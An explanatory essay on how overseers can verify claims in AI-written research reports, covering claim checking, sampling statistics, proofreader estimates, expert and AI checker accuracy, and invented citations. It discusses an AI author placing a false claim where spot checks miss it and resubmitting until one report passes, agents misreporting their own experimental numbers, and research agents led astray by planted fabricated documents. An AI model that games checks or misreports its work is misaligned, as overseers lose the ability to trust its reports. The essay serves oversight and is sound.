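A report can also be wrong about how two true statements are connected. In the paragraph about the bridge, claim 4 is that the repainting slowed the corrosion. A different tool might instead produce "The council repainted the bridge in 2010" and "Corrosion slowed after 2010." Both could be true even if corrosion slowed because the council had stopped salting the road, and the false explanation would go unchecked. Putting true events in the wrong order can mislead in the same way. For example, a clean inspection is more reassuring if it came after a repair than before it. To catch such errors, *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) has the model list events in chronological order.

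A report can also mislead readers by leaving facts out. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that tells how she lost her place in the line of succession, but not how she regained it and became queen. Wikipedia supports nearly every fact in the biography, and the omission does not lower its score.

*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) warns that splitting a report into claims can also introduce errors that are not in the report. For example, a sample list in the instructions of *CLATTER* (2025) splits "A blue motorcycle parked by paint chipped doors" into several claims, including "the doors are paint". Before counting a false claim on a list as an error in the report, the checker should confirm that the report actually makes that claim.

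### Accurate citations and true claims

When a report cites its sources, a reader can check whether each cited page supports the claim attached to it. This is useful, but it doesn't establish that the claim is true. Suppose the bridge report cites the council's website for the opening date, and the website does give 1962, but newspapers of the time show that the bridge opened in 1963. The claim is then false even though the cited page supports it. A claim can also be true when the cited page has nothing to do with it.

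The presence of a citation may be even weaker evidence that a sentence is supported. Min and colleagues examined biographies from the search engine Perplexity in 2023 and found citations on 36.0% of the supported sentences and 37.6% of the unsupported ones.

Checking only citations also misses every claim without one. *DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems with a checker that searches for evidence itself. The checker divides a report into sections and extracts statements about numbers, dates, events, people and the like. It then searches the web for evidence on each statement, whether or not the report cites a source, and labels the statement right, wrong or unknown. It uses the whole section when judging each statement, which reduces the risk of losing context.

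Wang and colleagues ran this check on 900 reports from nine AI research tools of 2025. Reports by Gemini 2.5 Pro contained 87 checkable statements on average, of which the checker labelled 67 right, 4 wrong and 16 unknown. Each of the nine tools averaged at least 1.8 statements labelled "wrong" per report. Experts agreed with the checker on 73% of a sample of 80 statements, so some of the "wrong" labels will be false alarms. The label "right" means only that the checker found support elsewhere on the web, so it may accept the council's wrong date if other websites have copied it.

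### Checking claims against known sources

Sometimes the only question is whether a text is faithful to the sources its author had. *Factored Verification* (George and Stuhlmüller, 2023), a study from Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant, examines this for summaries of scientific papers. A model divides each summary into claims and checks each one separately against the source. The method then multiplies the resulting probabilities, as in the product formula for independent errors.

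On a standard test, ChatGPT correctly classified 71.2% of summaries as faithful or unfaithful when it checked each claim in a separate request, compared with 63.3% when it listed and checked all the claims in a single request. For GPT-4, a stronger model, separate checks gave 76.2%, only slightly higher than the 75.5% from step-by-step reasoning about the whole summary.

George and Stuhlmüller then used the method on summaries of eight abstracts at a time. Many of the errors it found were subtle, such as a slight exaggeration of a result or an implied link between two unrelated findings. According to Elicit's *Factored Verification*, the two researchers initially missed more than half of the real errors in a small sample, and found them only after reading GPT-4's reasoning. About a third of GPT-4's flags were false alarms. The researchers agreed with every claim that GPT-4 had accepted, but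 this is only mildly reassuring if people tend to overlook the same errors.

The method also helped models correct their work. The number of detected errors rose by 37% when GPT-4 criticised and revised its summary as a whole, but the estimated number of errors per summary fell from 0.84 to 0.46 when it received separate criticisms of the unsupported sentences.

Many AI systems now write in several stages. They may summarise hundreds of documents, combine the summaries into chapters and write the final report from the chapters. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *VeriTrail*, trace each claim back through such a workflow. Suppose the final report claims that the bridge has needed no repairs since 2010:

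1. VeriTrail looks at the texts from which the system wrote the final report. It finds the same claim in a chapter on maintenance, so the claim has support at this stage.
2. It moves back to the summaries behind that chapter. They rule out only *major* repairs, so the claim no longer has full support.
3. It continues towards the original documents, in case it has overlooked something. If it finds no support there either, it rejects the claim and names the maintenance chapter as the likely place where the error arose.

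At each stage, VeriTrail quotes the sentences it relied on. A model selects them by number and the program copies them from the text, so the model cannot invent a quotation.

VeriTrail's user decides how many failures in a row end the search. In a test on 734 claims from book summaries, stopping after one failure caught 87% of the unsupported claims, but more than half of the flags were false alarms. Stopping after three caught 71%, and only about a quarter of the flags were false alarms. GPT-4.1 Mini, which received the whole book at once, caught 18%. An overseer who wants to find any error, and has people to examine the flags, would do better to stop after one failure. With either setting, VeriTrail accepts a claim that faithfully repeats a mistake in the original documents.

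### What no list of claims can contain

Suppose the bridge report lists the inspections the bridge passed in 2009, 2014 and 2019 but omits the one it failed in 2024. The report contains no false claim about the inspections, yet most readers will form a false belief. *SoK* attributes to Chan and colleagues the general point that a claim can be logically sound and still mislead, because readers infer more from it than the evidence supports.

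A checker can sometimes add what the text implies to the list of claims. Evidence can refute an implied claim such as "The bridge passed its most recent inspection," but the claim gets onto the list only if somebody notices the implication. The checker can also list faulty reasoning as a claim, such as "Three clean inspections are enough to show that the bridge is safe."

Other faults lie in the report as a whole. In *ReportLogic*, Zhao, Huan and colleagues (2026) compare reports on questions such as whether there is enough evidence for the conclusions, whether the steps from evidence to conclusion are explicit and whether the report considers counterarguments. They judge these separately from factual accuracy, since a report can have accurate statistics throughout and still not justify its conclusion.

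But to find the failed inspection, a checker has to start from the bridge rather than the report, for example by asking the council for a list of every inspection. Reading the report more closely will not uncover it, because the text contains no sign of it.

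## How many claims must be sampled to catch a false one?

An overseer with a list of a report's 300 claims may have time to check only some of them. Auditors face the same problem with invoices, and factories with deliveries of parts. Both have long relied on random samples. The number of claims the overseer has to check depends mostly on how many are false.

### From one check to 285

Suppose a share *p* of the claims is false. A claim picked at random is true with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* independent picks are all true with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. So

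P(at least one false claim among *k* checks) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If 5% of the claims are false, 14 checks have about an even chance of catching one, and 59 checks have a 95% chance. *Audit sampling* (1983), a guide from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, also gives 59 for a 95% chance, and 149 if the error rate is 2%. Auditors call this discovery sampling when they expect no errors and choose a sample large enough that it is likely to include one if the error rate is high.

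The formula allows the same claim to be drawn twice. But an overseer with a list of 300 claims would cross off each one after checking it, which makes the sample more efficient. Suppose *D* of the report's *n* claims are false. A sample of *k* claims misses the first false one with probability (*n* − *k*)/*n*. If it does, it misses the second with probability (*n* − *k* − 1)/(*n* − 1), and so on. Multiplying these *D* fractions gives the chance that the sample misses every false claim. *Presence/Absence Discovery Sampling (Discover Unacceptable Grid Cells)*, from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, uses this calculation to decide how many patches of a room to swab for contamination.

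If exactly one claim is false, only the first fraction remains, so the chance of catching it is *k*/*n*. The table shows the results for the 300-claim report.

| False claims among 300 | Chance that 30 checks catch one | Chance that 59 checks catch one | Checks needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 80% | 97% | 54 |
| 5 | 41% | 67% | 135 |
| 3 | 27% | 48% | 189 |
| 2 | 19% | 36% | 233 |
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 285 |

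Sampling is therefore good at exposing a report with many false claims but poor at finding a single one, especially in a long report. If 5% of claims are false, about 59 random checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one, whether the text has 3,000 claims or three million. The AICPA likewise treats any list of more than 5,000 items as if it were infinite. But if only one step in a million-step proof is false, 59 random checks have a 0.006% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance takes 950,000 checks.

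These figures hold whether or not the errors are independent. If one misread drawing caused errors in forty calculations in the same chapter, a random sample is as likely to catch at least one of them as it would be if they were scattered through the report.

An overseer can also check claims one at a time and stop at the first confirmed error. This takes about 19 checks on average if 15 of the 300 claims are false, and about 150 if only one is.

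Factories use a more tolerant version called acceptance sampling. A buyer takes a random sample from a delivery and accepts the whole delivery if the number of defective parts stays below a set limit. AICPA describes a similar plan for auditors, with up to four steps. The auditor examines 50 items, stops with a good result if all pass, stops with a bad one after four failures, and otherwise draws about 50 more. Such plans suit people who can accept a few defects, but someone checking whether a report contains *any* false claim can't allow even one in the sample.

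### When the checker misses errors

So far we have assumed that the checker recognises every false claim in the sample. PNNL makes the same assumption about its swabs. Auditors know this is optimistic. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard for audit sampling, warns that an auditor may examine every transaction and still miss a misstatement.

If the checker catches a share *c* of the false claims it looks at, *p* in the first formula becomes *c* × *p*. With a catch rate of 80% and an error rate of 5%, the overseer needs to plan for 74 checks instead of 59. According to *Using Ancillary Information to Reduce Sample Size in Discovery Sampling*, from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, auditors often add items to the sample to allow for measurement errors, but may have to drop them under pressure from clients if they cannot say how many are needed.

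The same weakness matters much more when only one claim is false. The chance of catching it with *k* checks is *c* × *k*/300, so 30 checks give 8%. Checking the whole report gives only 80%, so no sample can reach 95%. Adding a second, equally good checker whose misses are independent of the first's would raise the combined catch rate to 96%. Both would still have to check 297 of the 300 claims to have a 95% chance of catching the false one.

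### What a clean sample proves

Suppose an overseer checks 60 random claims and finds all of them true. To estimate how high the error rate could still be, we find the rate *p* at which all 60 would be true only one time in twenty. Solving (1 − *p*)⁶⁰ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 4.9%. For any reasonably large sample of *k* claims, the answer is close to 3/*k*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

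*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule, the rule of three, to surgeons reporting operations without any complications. *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (Cook, 2010) applies it to proofreading. After 20 pages without a typo, up to 15% of pages may still contain one, and after 200, up to 1.5%. The limit falls as the sample grows, but it doesn't reach zero until the proofreader has read every page.

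If an overseer checks 60 of the bridge report's 300 claims and finds none false, the upper limit is 5%, or 15 false claims. The more exact calculation, which accounts for the list's size, lowers the limit to 13, so the overseer still cannot rule out 13 false claims among the 240 unchecked ones.

The 95% in these statements describes the method. If more than 5% of the claims were false, fewer than one sample in twenty would turn up no false claims. It is not the probability that this particular report has a low error rate, let alone no errors, since those probabilities also depend on what the overseer believed beforehand. Someone who thought it equally likely that the report had one false claim or none would still put the chance of a false claim at 44% after checking 60 claims and finding none false.

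Starting from a neutral assumption doesn't avoid this, because there is more than one. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that different ways of expressing ignorance can give conflicting advice when a sample contains no cases of what is being counted. In the bridge report, if every error rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely at the start, then after 60 clean checks the chance that the other 240 claims are all true is 20%. Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to rates near the two extremes, and the chance becomes 45%. The paper recommends using whatever is already known. If the system's earlier reports strongly indicate independent errors in 1% of claims, the chance that the other 240 are all true is 9%, with or without the clean sample.

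### Choosing claims by importance and risk

Auditors rarely rely on random sampling alone. AICPA describes a company that bought $2 million of equipment and buildings in a year. Five purchases account for $1.6 million and 400 small ones for the rest. The auditor may examine all five large purchases and then decide whether to sample the small ones. An overseer could likewise check every claim used to calculate the bridge's strength, perhaps 20 of them, and sample the other 280. The sample might miss a false claim about a repainting, but a wrong figure for the steel would get through only if the checker failed to spot it.

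The overseer can also start with the claims most likely to be wrong, such as new calculations rather than figures copied from official records. How much this helps depends on how well the overseer judges which claims are risky. Suppose one of 300 claims is false, 60 look risky, and there is time to check 60. A random sample has a 20% chance of catching the error. Checking the risky-looking claims instead raises that to 80% if there is an 80% chance that the error is among them. If the overseer has misjudged the risk and the chance is really 10%, checking only those claims is half as likely to catch the error as a random sample.

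A compromise is to check 30 of the risky claims and 30 of the others, chosen at random within each group. With the good guess, this catches the error 42.5% of the time. If the error is outside the risky group, the chance of catching it is 12.5%, compared with zero when only risky claims are checked.

The benefit of a good ranking also shows up in the claims that nobody reviews. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which deals with reviewing the answers of language models, gives a formula that works equally well for claims:

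error rate among unreviewed claims = overall error rate × (1 − share of errors caught) / (1 − share of claims reviewed)

Suppose 15 of the 300 claims are false, and the overseer reviews the 60 that a model ranks as most suspicious. If those 60 include 9 of the false claims, and the overseer recognises them, 6 false claims remain among the 240 unreviewed ones, a rate of 2.5%. A random sample of 60 would contain 3 false claims on average, leaving 5% of the unreviewed claims false. The ranking therefore halves the error rate among unreviewed claims, but to leave no false claims unreviewed, the model would have to rank all 15 in the top 60.

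### Drawing the sample after the text is fixed

A sample that only looks random can mislead even when nobody is trying to cheat. AICPA describes a construction company's payroll that lists workers in teams of ten, with the crew leader first in each team. An auditor who examines every tenth name will get either all the crew leaders or none. Checking only one chapter of a report is risky for a similar reason, because the errors may all be in another. Selecting claims with random numbers gives each claim, and each combination of claims of the same size, an equal chance of being chosen, as the formulas require.

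The list of claims also has to be complete, because a sample with no false claims is no evidence about details that the extraction tool left off the list. Similarly, an auditor can't find unbilled shipments by sampling a company's bills.

Random selection matters even more if the author may want to hide an error. An author who knows that the overseer checks the risky-looking claims can put the false one among the routine ones. Random selection removes this advantage, provided that the overseer draws the numbers after the text is final. An author who learns the selection earlier can easily make sure those 60 claims are true and leave the rest alone. The overseer should therefore store a copy of the report and its list of claims before drawing the numbers, and treat any later change as a new report.

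If an author plants one false claim among 300, checking 60 at random will miss it four times out of five. No other way of choosing 60 claims guarantees better odds against an author who knows the method. Similar lower limits apply to spot checks in general.

Repeated attempts also weaken sampling, especially when an AI system can produce a new report in minutes. A report with 15 false claims passes 59 random checks only 3.4% of the time, but a system that submits twenty such reports, each with its own sample, has an even chance of getting at least one through. An overseer who sees only the report that passed would badly overestimate the evidence from its clean sample, so the record has to include the reports that failed.

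### Planting errors to measure the checker

All of these calculations need the checker's catch rate, and one way to measure it is to plant errors. Suppose someone alters 20 true claims in the bridge report to make them false, and records the changes. A checker who doesn't know this finds 16 of the 20, a catch rate of 80%. The same checker also finds 8 errors that nobody planted. If the checker is equally good at finding both kinds, those 8 are 80% of the real errors, so there were 10 to begin with and 2 are left. The planted errors then have to be removed. DeepFact, a benchmark for fact-checking research reports, used planted errors to test experts.

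Twenty planted errors give only a rough estimate of the catch rate. Finding 16 of them is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 56% to 94%, so the report could contain between 8 and 14 real errors, including the 8 already found.

A worse problem is that planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tests how many planted errors models notice when they review research papers. In one example, the researchers changed a speed-up of 2.25 times to 2.5 times in one place but left the original figure in the results section. In another, a paper said that it used the same data for training and evaluation, although its description of the set-up said the opposite. A careful reader can catch such errors without knowing the subject, because the paper contradicts itself, but many real errors cause no contradiction. If the checker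 of the bridge report catches 80% of planted errors but only 40% of real ones, then the 8 real errors found were out of 20, and 12 are left instead of 2.

The remedy is to plant mistakes that people have really made. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which Briand and colleagues had professionals inspect four software specifications. The researchers had put back into each specification between 15 and 29 defects that its writers had made and later corrected. An overseer could do the same with errors from earlier reports by the same AI system.

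### Comparing two proofreaders

Two proofreaders can also estimate how many errors remain without planting any, by reading the same text independently. The mathematician George Pólya described this method in *Probabilities in Proofreading* (1976). Suppose the first proofreader finds 12 errors and the second finds 10, including 8 that the first also found.

1. The first proofreader found 8 of the second one's 10 errors, which suggests a catch rate of 80%.
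2. If the 12 errors that the first proofreader found are 80% of the total, the total is 15.
3. Together the two found 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 different errors, so one is left.

If two readers find *a* and *b* errors, with *c* in common, the estimated total is *ab*/*c*. Weisstein's *Proofreading Mistakes* gives the estimated number that both missed as (*a* − *c*)(*b* − *c*)/*c*. Ecologists call this method capture-recapture. They use it to estimate animal populations by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example* traces Pólya's estimate to a 1949 paper by Deming and Chandra Sekhar, and says demographers use it to estimate numbers of vital events, such as births and deaths. According to Takamatsu and colleagues, software engineers have applied it to inspections since 1992.

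The formula divides by zero if the proofreaders found no errors in common. Chapman's version, (*a* + 1)(*b* + 1)/(*c* + 1) − 1, avoids this and gives 14.9 in the example. Small numbers remain a problem for both formulas. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, proved that Pólya's estimate is very likely to be close when the proofreaders are independent and the text contains many errors. At the example's catch rates of 80% and 67%, a text needs about 10,000 errors before the theorem guarantees, with 95% probability, an estimate within 20% of the true number. The estimate may do well with far fewer errors, but the theorem gives no guarantee for a text with 15.

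False alarms push the estimate up, because two proofreaders rarely raise the same one. If each proofreader also reports three false alarms, the formula gives 15 × 13 / 8, or about 24, instead of 15. Takamatsu and colleagues saw this effect when they counted how often parts of a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis refer to one another. Only 82% of the references found by a simple text search were real, and when they combined the search with a complete index, the formula gave 1.22 times the true number. So the overseer should confirm every reported error before counting it. The estimate will also be too high if the proofreaders divide the work, for example into dates and calculations, because they will find few of the same errors even if both are thorough.

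### Errors that both proofreaders miss

Pólya called the independence of the two proofreaders "an essential assumption". The assumption fails whenever some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose the bridge report contains 10 more errors about the chemistry of the paint, and neither proofreader knows any chemistry. They still find 12 and 10 errors with 8 in common, so the estimate is still one missed error, although the true number is now 11.

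The formula can mislead even when errors differ less extremely in difficulty. Imagine 20 errors, 10 easy ones that each proofreader catches 90% of the time and 10 hard ones that each catches 10% of the time. On average, each proofreader finds 10 errors, and they have about 8.2 in common, nearly all of them easy. The formula then estimates a total of 12.2. Together they have found 11.8, so the text seems almost free of errors, but more than eight remain. *Hazards of optimal proofreading* reports similar distortions from assuming that all errors are equally easy to catch. In one case that the paper considers plausible, with an average catch rate of 90%, the expected number of remaining errors was 22 times the estimate.

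Language models also share such blind spots. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts with 150 planted errors. Two models from different companies, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, found 85 of the errors between them. One found 56 and the other 64, with 35 in common. Pólya's formula estimates from these counts that there were about 102 errors in total. An overseer who trusted the formula would therefore expect 17 more errors, but 65 remained.

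Using one model twice is likely to be worse than using two different models. In Song's experiment, two separate reviews by the same model shared 52% of the errors that either found, compared with 37% to 46% for different models. A larger overlap makes both reviews look more thorough, which lowers the estimate of how many errors they missed, even if they agree only because the model overlooks the same errors each time.

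## How well do experts and AI checkers judge the claims in research reports?

An overseer who samples claims needs to know what share of the false ones a checker will recognise. On research reports, even specialists recognise a smaller share than one might hope. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. It tested people and AI checkers on the work of deep-research agents, which are AI systems that search the web and write long reports with citations.

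### Specialists on their own

Huang and colleagues recruited PhD students who had published in fields such as control theory, environmental engineering and public health. Each student wrote six research questions in their specialty, and three AI systems wrote reports answering them. The student then picked the three reports they felt most confident about, one from each system, and judged about 40 claims in each.

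Nearly a quarter of these claims were hidden tests with known answers. Of the 143 tests, 23 were true and 120 were seeded errors, sentences from the reports that the researchers had altered to imitate real mistakes by such systems. In one sentence about antibiotic resistance in soil, they swapped the two papers credited with the findings. In another, they changed one resistance gene per 1,000 bacteria to one per 300. The students knew about the hidden tests and had to pass them to receive full pay.

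The students judged 87 of the 143 known-answer claims correctly (60.8%). Rejecting every claim without reading it would have scored 84%, because 120 of them were false. The students made 56 mistakes, and since only 23 claims were true, at least 33 of those mistakes were false claims they accepted. They therefore caught between 53% and 73% of the false claims.

In a trial run, a difficult claim could take hours to check, and annotators paid less attention the longer they worked. Specialists also became slower and less accurate when a report went slightly outside their topic. But only five students took part (15 reports at three per student), so another group might do noticeably better or worse.

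### Auditing an AI checker's verdicts

The same students did much better when they had an AI checker's arguments to examine. Huang and colleagues call the procedure Audit-then-Score:

1. The expert judges each claim alone, and these verdicts form the first answer key.
2. An AI checker judges the same claims. Where it disagrees with the key, it submits its own verdict with evidence.
3. The expert compares the two arguments and changes the key only if the AI's is stronger.
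4. A better AI checker challenges the revised key, and the expert audits again.

The students did three rounds of this. They knew that both they and the AI checkers made mistakes, but not how accurate the checkers were. The students' accuracy on the known-answer claims rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%.

Huang and colleagues also published a breakdown of who was right before and after an audit. Its totals match the first round. The last column converts the percentages into numbers of claims.

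| Expert alone | AI checker | Expert after audit | Share | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% | 32 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% | 19 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% | 16 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% | 4 |

Experts switched to the AI's verdict in 32 of the 40 cases where the AI was right and they were wrong, but in only 4 of the 23 cases where the AI was wrong and they were right. Together they judged 115 claims correctly, compared with 104 for the AI alone and 87 for the experts alone. More than half of the 28 remaining mistakes are the 16 claims that both misjudged, and an audit that starts from disagreements will not find those.

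Some of the improvement may come simply from looking at a claim again, since the study had no group that did so without AI help. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) did compare people with and without such help. They built a research system that records every step of its work, and an "audit agent" that can search this record, trace a claim back to its analysis and rerun it. Scientists who used the audit agent found 14 times as many real errors as scientists who reviewed the work by hand. This ratio doesn't show how many errors both groups missed.

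Auditing also takes less time than checking from scratch. In DeepFact, the experts spent 65.5% of their time on the solo round and the rest on the three audits. In total, they worked more than 400 hours on 944 claims, or at least 25 minutes per claim. At the students' average pay of about $30 an hour, checking and auditing the 300 claims of the bridge report in the same way would cost roughly $3,800.

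### What AI checkers catch, and for how much

Huang and colleagues then used the final answer key to score AI checkers on all 621 test claims. They counted a claim as unsupported if the evidence contradicted it or was inconclusive. The catch rates in the table are calculated from the published scores, which imply that about 61% of the test claims were supported. GPT-Researcher is an open-source research agent that the team turned into a checker, and DeepFact-Eval is the team's own checker. The checkers used GPT-4.1 in every row except the last.

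| Checker | Accuracy | Unsupported claims caught | Supported claims rejected | Cost for 300 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 77% | 63% | negligible |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 80% | 59% | negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 22% | 1% | $54 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 56% | 11% | $63 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 76% | 12% | $348 |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 80% | 8% | not given |

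A checker's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it finds false claims. SAFE has one of the lowest accuracy scores, yet it catches about as many unsupported claims as the best checker. It catches so many because it rejects claims readily, including more than half of the supported ones. It reads only search snippets and often rejects a claim when a search fails. GPT-Researcher is more accurate, but it accepts almost any claim that its sources discuss in similar terms, so it misses nearly four in five unsupported claims.

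DeepFact-Eval avoids both faults by reading more. It takes context from the whole report, searches for relevant documents and summarises them. It then queries each document for details the summary left out, and searches again if it still lacks enough evidence. With GPT-4.1, this cost $1.16 per claim at December 2025 prices, or $348 for 300 claims.

Checking ten related claims at a time cuts the cost to 21 cents per claim. It also lowers the share of false claims caught from 76% to 56%, so it is a poor way to save money for an overseer looking for a single false claim. Huang and colleagues describe the loss of quality as minimal, and accuracy does fall by only seven points.

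Even the version with GPT-5 leaves work for people. If three of the bridge report's 300 claims are false, then at the rates in the table this version would flag two or three of them, along with about 24 true ones. Somebody would still have to check about 27 claims, instead of 300.

DeepFact-Eval may owe some of its lead to having been the challenger in two of the three audit rounds, where its arguments helped shape the answer key later used to grade it. The experts had to agree to every change, but the key may still favour its way of reasoning. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this risk for future updates and plan to have experts re-audit the key whenever more than 5% of the verdicts change.

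DeepFact-Eval also did well on answer keys it had not helped create. On SciFact, an older collection of scientific claims, it agreed with 84.6% of the labels. After examining the disagreements, Huang and colleagues estimated that it had judged 94.7% of the claims correctly. For example, SciFact labels as true the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer. The cited evidence ruled out a link only for the gene's common variants, and a rare variant is known to raise the risk.

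### How many claims turn out to be false

Excluding the seeded errors, 27.0% of DeepFact's test claims were unsupported. This is not the error rate of an average report, because Huang and colleagues aimed to draw three-quarters of their sample from the claims most important to a report's argument. They also oversampled claims that an AI checker already doubted.

Not all of these unsupported claims are false. One report said that 75% of American participants in a 2024 trial preferred an injected HIV drug to daily pills. That claim was wrong, because the trial was still running and the cited press release did not mention it. Another report called a method "the most promising approach" to scheduling in changing conditions. The expert found no evidence that settled whether this was true, so that sentence can't be used to show that the report contains a false claim.

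Another measure is how often the cited source supports the claim. *DR³-Eval* (Xie, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight models, most of them from 2025, on research tasks with a fixed collection of documents. With the smallest collection reported, the share of supported claims ranged from 42% for a small Qwen model to 87% for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-4.1 met 83% of the task requirements, but its sources supported only 56% of its claims.

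Professional readers apply a stricter standard. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026) had former management consultants grade reports on 70 tasks. The source files contained traps such as inconsistent units and footnotes that contradicted the main text. An acceptable report had to pass at least 80% of the factual and other checks written for its task and earn high marks for accuracy, reasoning and presentation. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each met this standard in only 12.9% of their reports, and OpenAI's o3 met it in 15.7%.

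Evaluations of newer systems often don't measure whether claims are true. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes ChatGPT Deep Research with GPT-6, but it scores how useful a report is compared with others on the same question, so readers can't tell from a high score how many of the report's claims are false.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on recent models. Nine AI agents each ran their own experiments on 15 open research problems and wrote a paper on each problem. GPT-6 Astra judged whether the papers described the work honestly, and 21 of the 135 passed. Astra's own papers did best, with 11 of 15 passing, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 with 4. No paper by the other six agents passed.

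These numbers depend heavily on the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers, it passed twice as many as Astra had. It still ranked the agents' makers in the same order, which suggests that Astra was not simply favouring its own company.

Most failures were mismatches between the paper and the work behind it. One paper claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320, and another claimed ten repetitions of an experiment that the agent had run nine times. Alfaqeeh and colleagues then traced 211 reported numbers back to the agents' files by hand and could not support 53. Six had no source in the files, and the other 47 appeared there as the result of a different experiment or as something else. For example, a multiplier of 1.57 was actually the number of seconds a step had taken.

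Searching the files for each number automatically accepts between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers, because nearly all of them appear somewhere in the files. A checker based on Opus 5.5 did better, catching 64% of the unsupported numbers, but it still accepted 19 of the 53. It also correctly accepted 95% of the numbers that did have the right source. Opus was given only three candidate entries for each number, so it might catch more with access to all the files.

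Alfaqeeh and colleagues also wrote a simple program that compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels in the files. It approved 85 numbers, of which 78 were correct. Most of the numbers it did not approve were also correct, so a lack of approval is not evidence of an error. When both the program and Opus approved a number, it was correct in 51 of 52 cases. An overseer could accept those numbers and spend the time checking the rest.

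### When the sources themselves are false

Checking a claim against sources is only as reliable as the sources. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an agent finds a fabricated document. For each of 100 research tasks, they chose a false conclusion and generated papers, news articles, blog entries and social media posts that argued for it. They added these to the material the agents could search, without publishing anything on the web. They then counted how many final reports presented the false conclusion as their own.

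Research agents never adopted the false conclusion when they saw no fabricated documents. With one fabricated document, they adopted it in 54.7% of cases on average, across two open-source research systems each running on three different models. Five documents raised the average only slightly, to 58.3%. Timing had a larger effect. Agents that saw the false material early adopted its conclusion in about 40% of cases, compared with 85.5% for those that saw it just before writing the report. This may be because agents that still have research to do can find better evidence.

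Fabricated documents also persuaded the agents more often when they looked like papers (61% of cases) than when they looked like social media posts (37.5%). Google's Gemini Deep Research, the one commercial system in the study, adopted the conclusion in 27% of cases with one document and 54% with three, but in only 8% when the three came from institutions of low standing.

These models can recognise the documents as false. Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models all rejected it when asked to verify it with a search engine. Three of them also powered the research agents, and in that role they often accepted documents they had rejected as checkers. *Solving versus Verifying* found a similar gap when models were given contradictory tax cases.

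Asking for verification helps, but many reports still contain the false conclusion. On one of the open-source systems, it appeared in 60% to 76% of reports, depending on the model. Telling the system to confirm important claims with independent sources lowered this to between 37% and 57%. When a second agent checked and corrected the finished report claim by claim, the range was 20% to 58%. The second agent searched the same material, including the fabricated documents, so it could find the false evidence again.

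The study doesn't show how often agents meet fabricated documents in ordinary use. It shows that a single one can be enough.

### Invented references in published reports

Published reports have also cited sources that do not exist. In October 2025 the Associated Press reported that the consulting firm Deloitte would refund the Australian government part of a fee of about A$440,000 for reviewing a system that automatically penalises welfare recipients. Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, read the published review and saw that it credited a law professor at the same university with a book he had never heard of, which turned out not to exist. He then found other invented references. The review also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. The corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used GPT-4o.

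A month later *The Independent*, a news outlet in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, found citations of non-existent papers in a health-care staffing plan. The province had paid Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million for the plan. Some of the citations credited real researchers with papers they had never written.

In both cases, outsiders noticed the problem only after publication. Deloitte and the two governments can't have looked up every reference and acted on the result before publication.

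Checking whether a cited book exists is the easy part, because it requires a library catalogue and no knowledge of welfare law. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) describes how a program can do most of this checking. The program looks up a reference's identification number in OpenAlex, a public index of research publications. If there is no number, it searches for the title and compares the first author and year. A model that can search the web then checks any references that remain unclear.

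An invented reference also shows that a report contains a false claim, because listing a source implies that it exists. The sentence that cites it may still be true. In the Australian case, the government department said that the corrections had not affected the review's recommendations. Rudge was less reassured because the new version sometimes replaced one invented reference with several real ones, which suggested to Rudge that the original claim had never been based on any particular source.

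Showing that every cited source exists is even weaker evidence that a report's claims are true. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes between sources that do not exist and sources that exist but do not support the claim. It cites an earlier test in which the cited page supported the claim 94% of the time for Claude with web search, but only 78% of the time for OpenAI's Deep Research. In an example from *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), an AI report cited a PwC press release for the claim that the firm would invest $1 billion in AI, about 0.5% of its annual fee income. The press release contains only the first figure. The system had taken the second from other documents without citing them.

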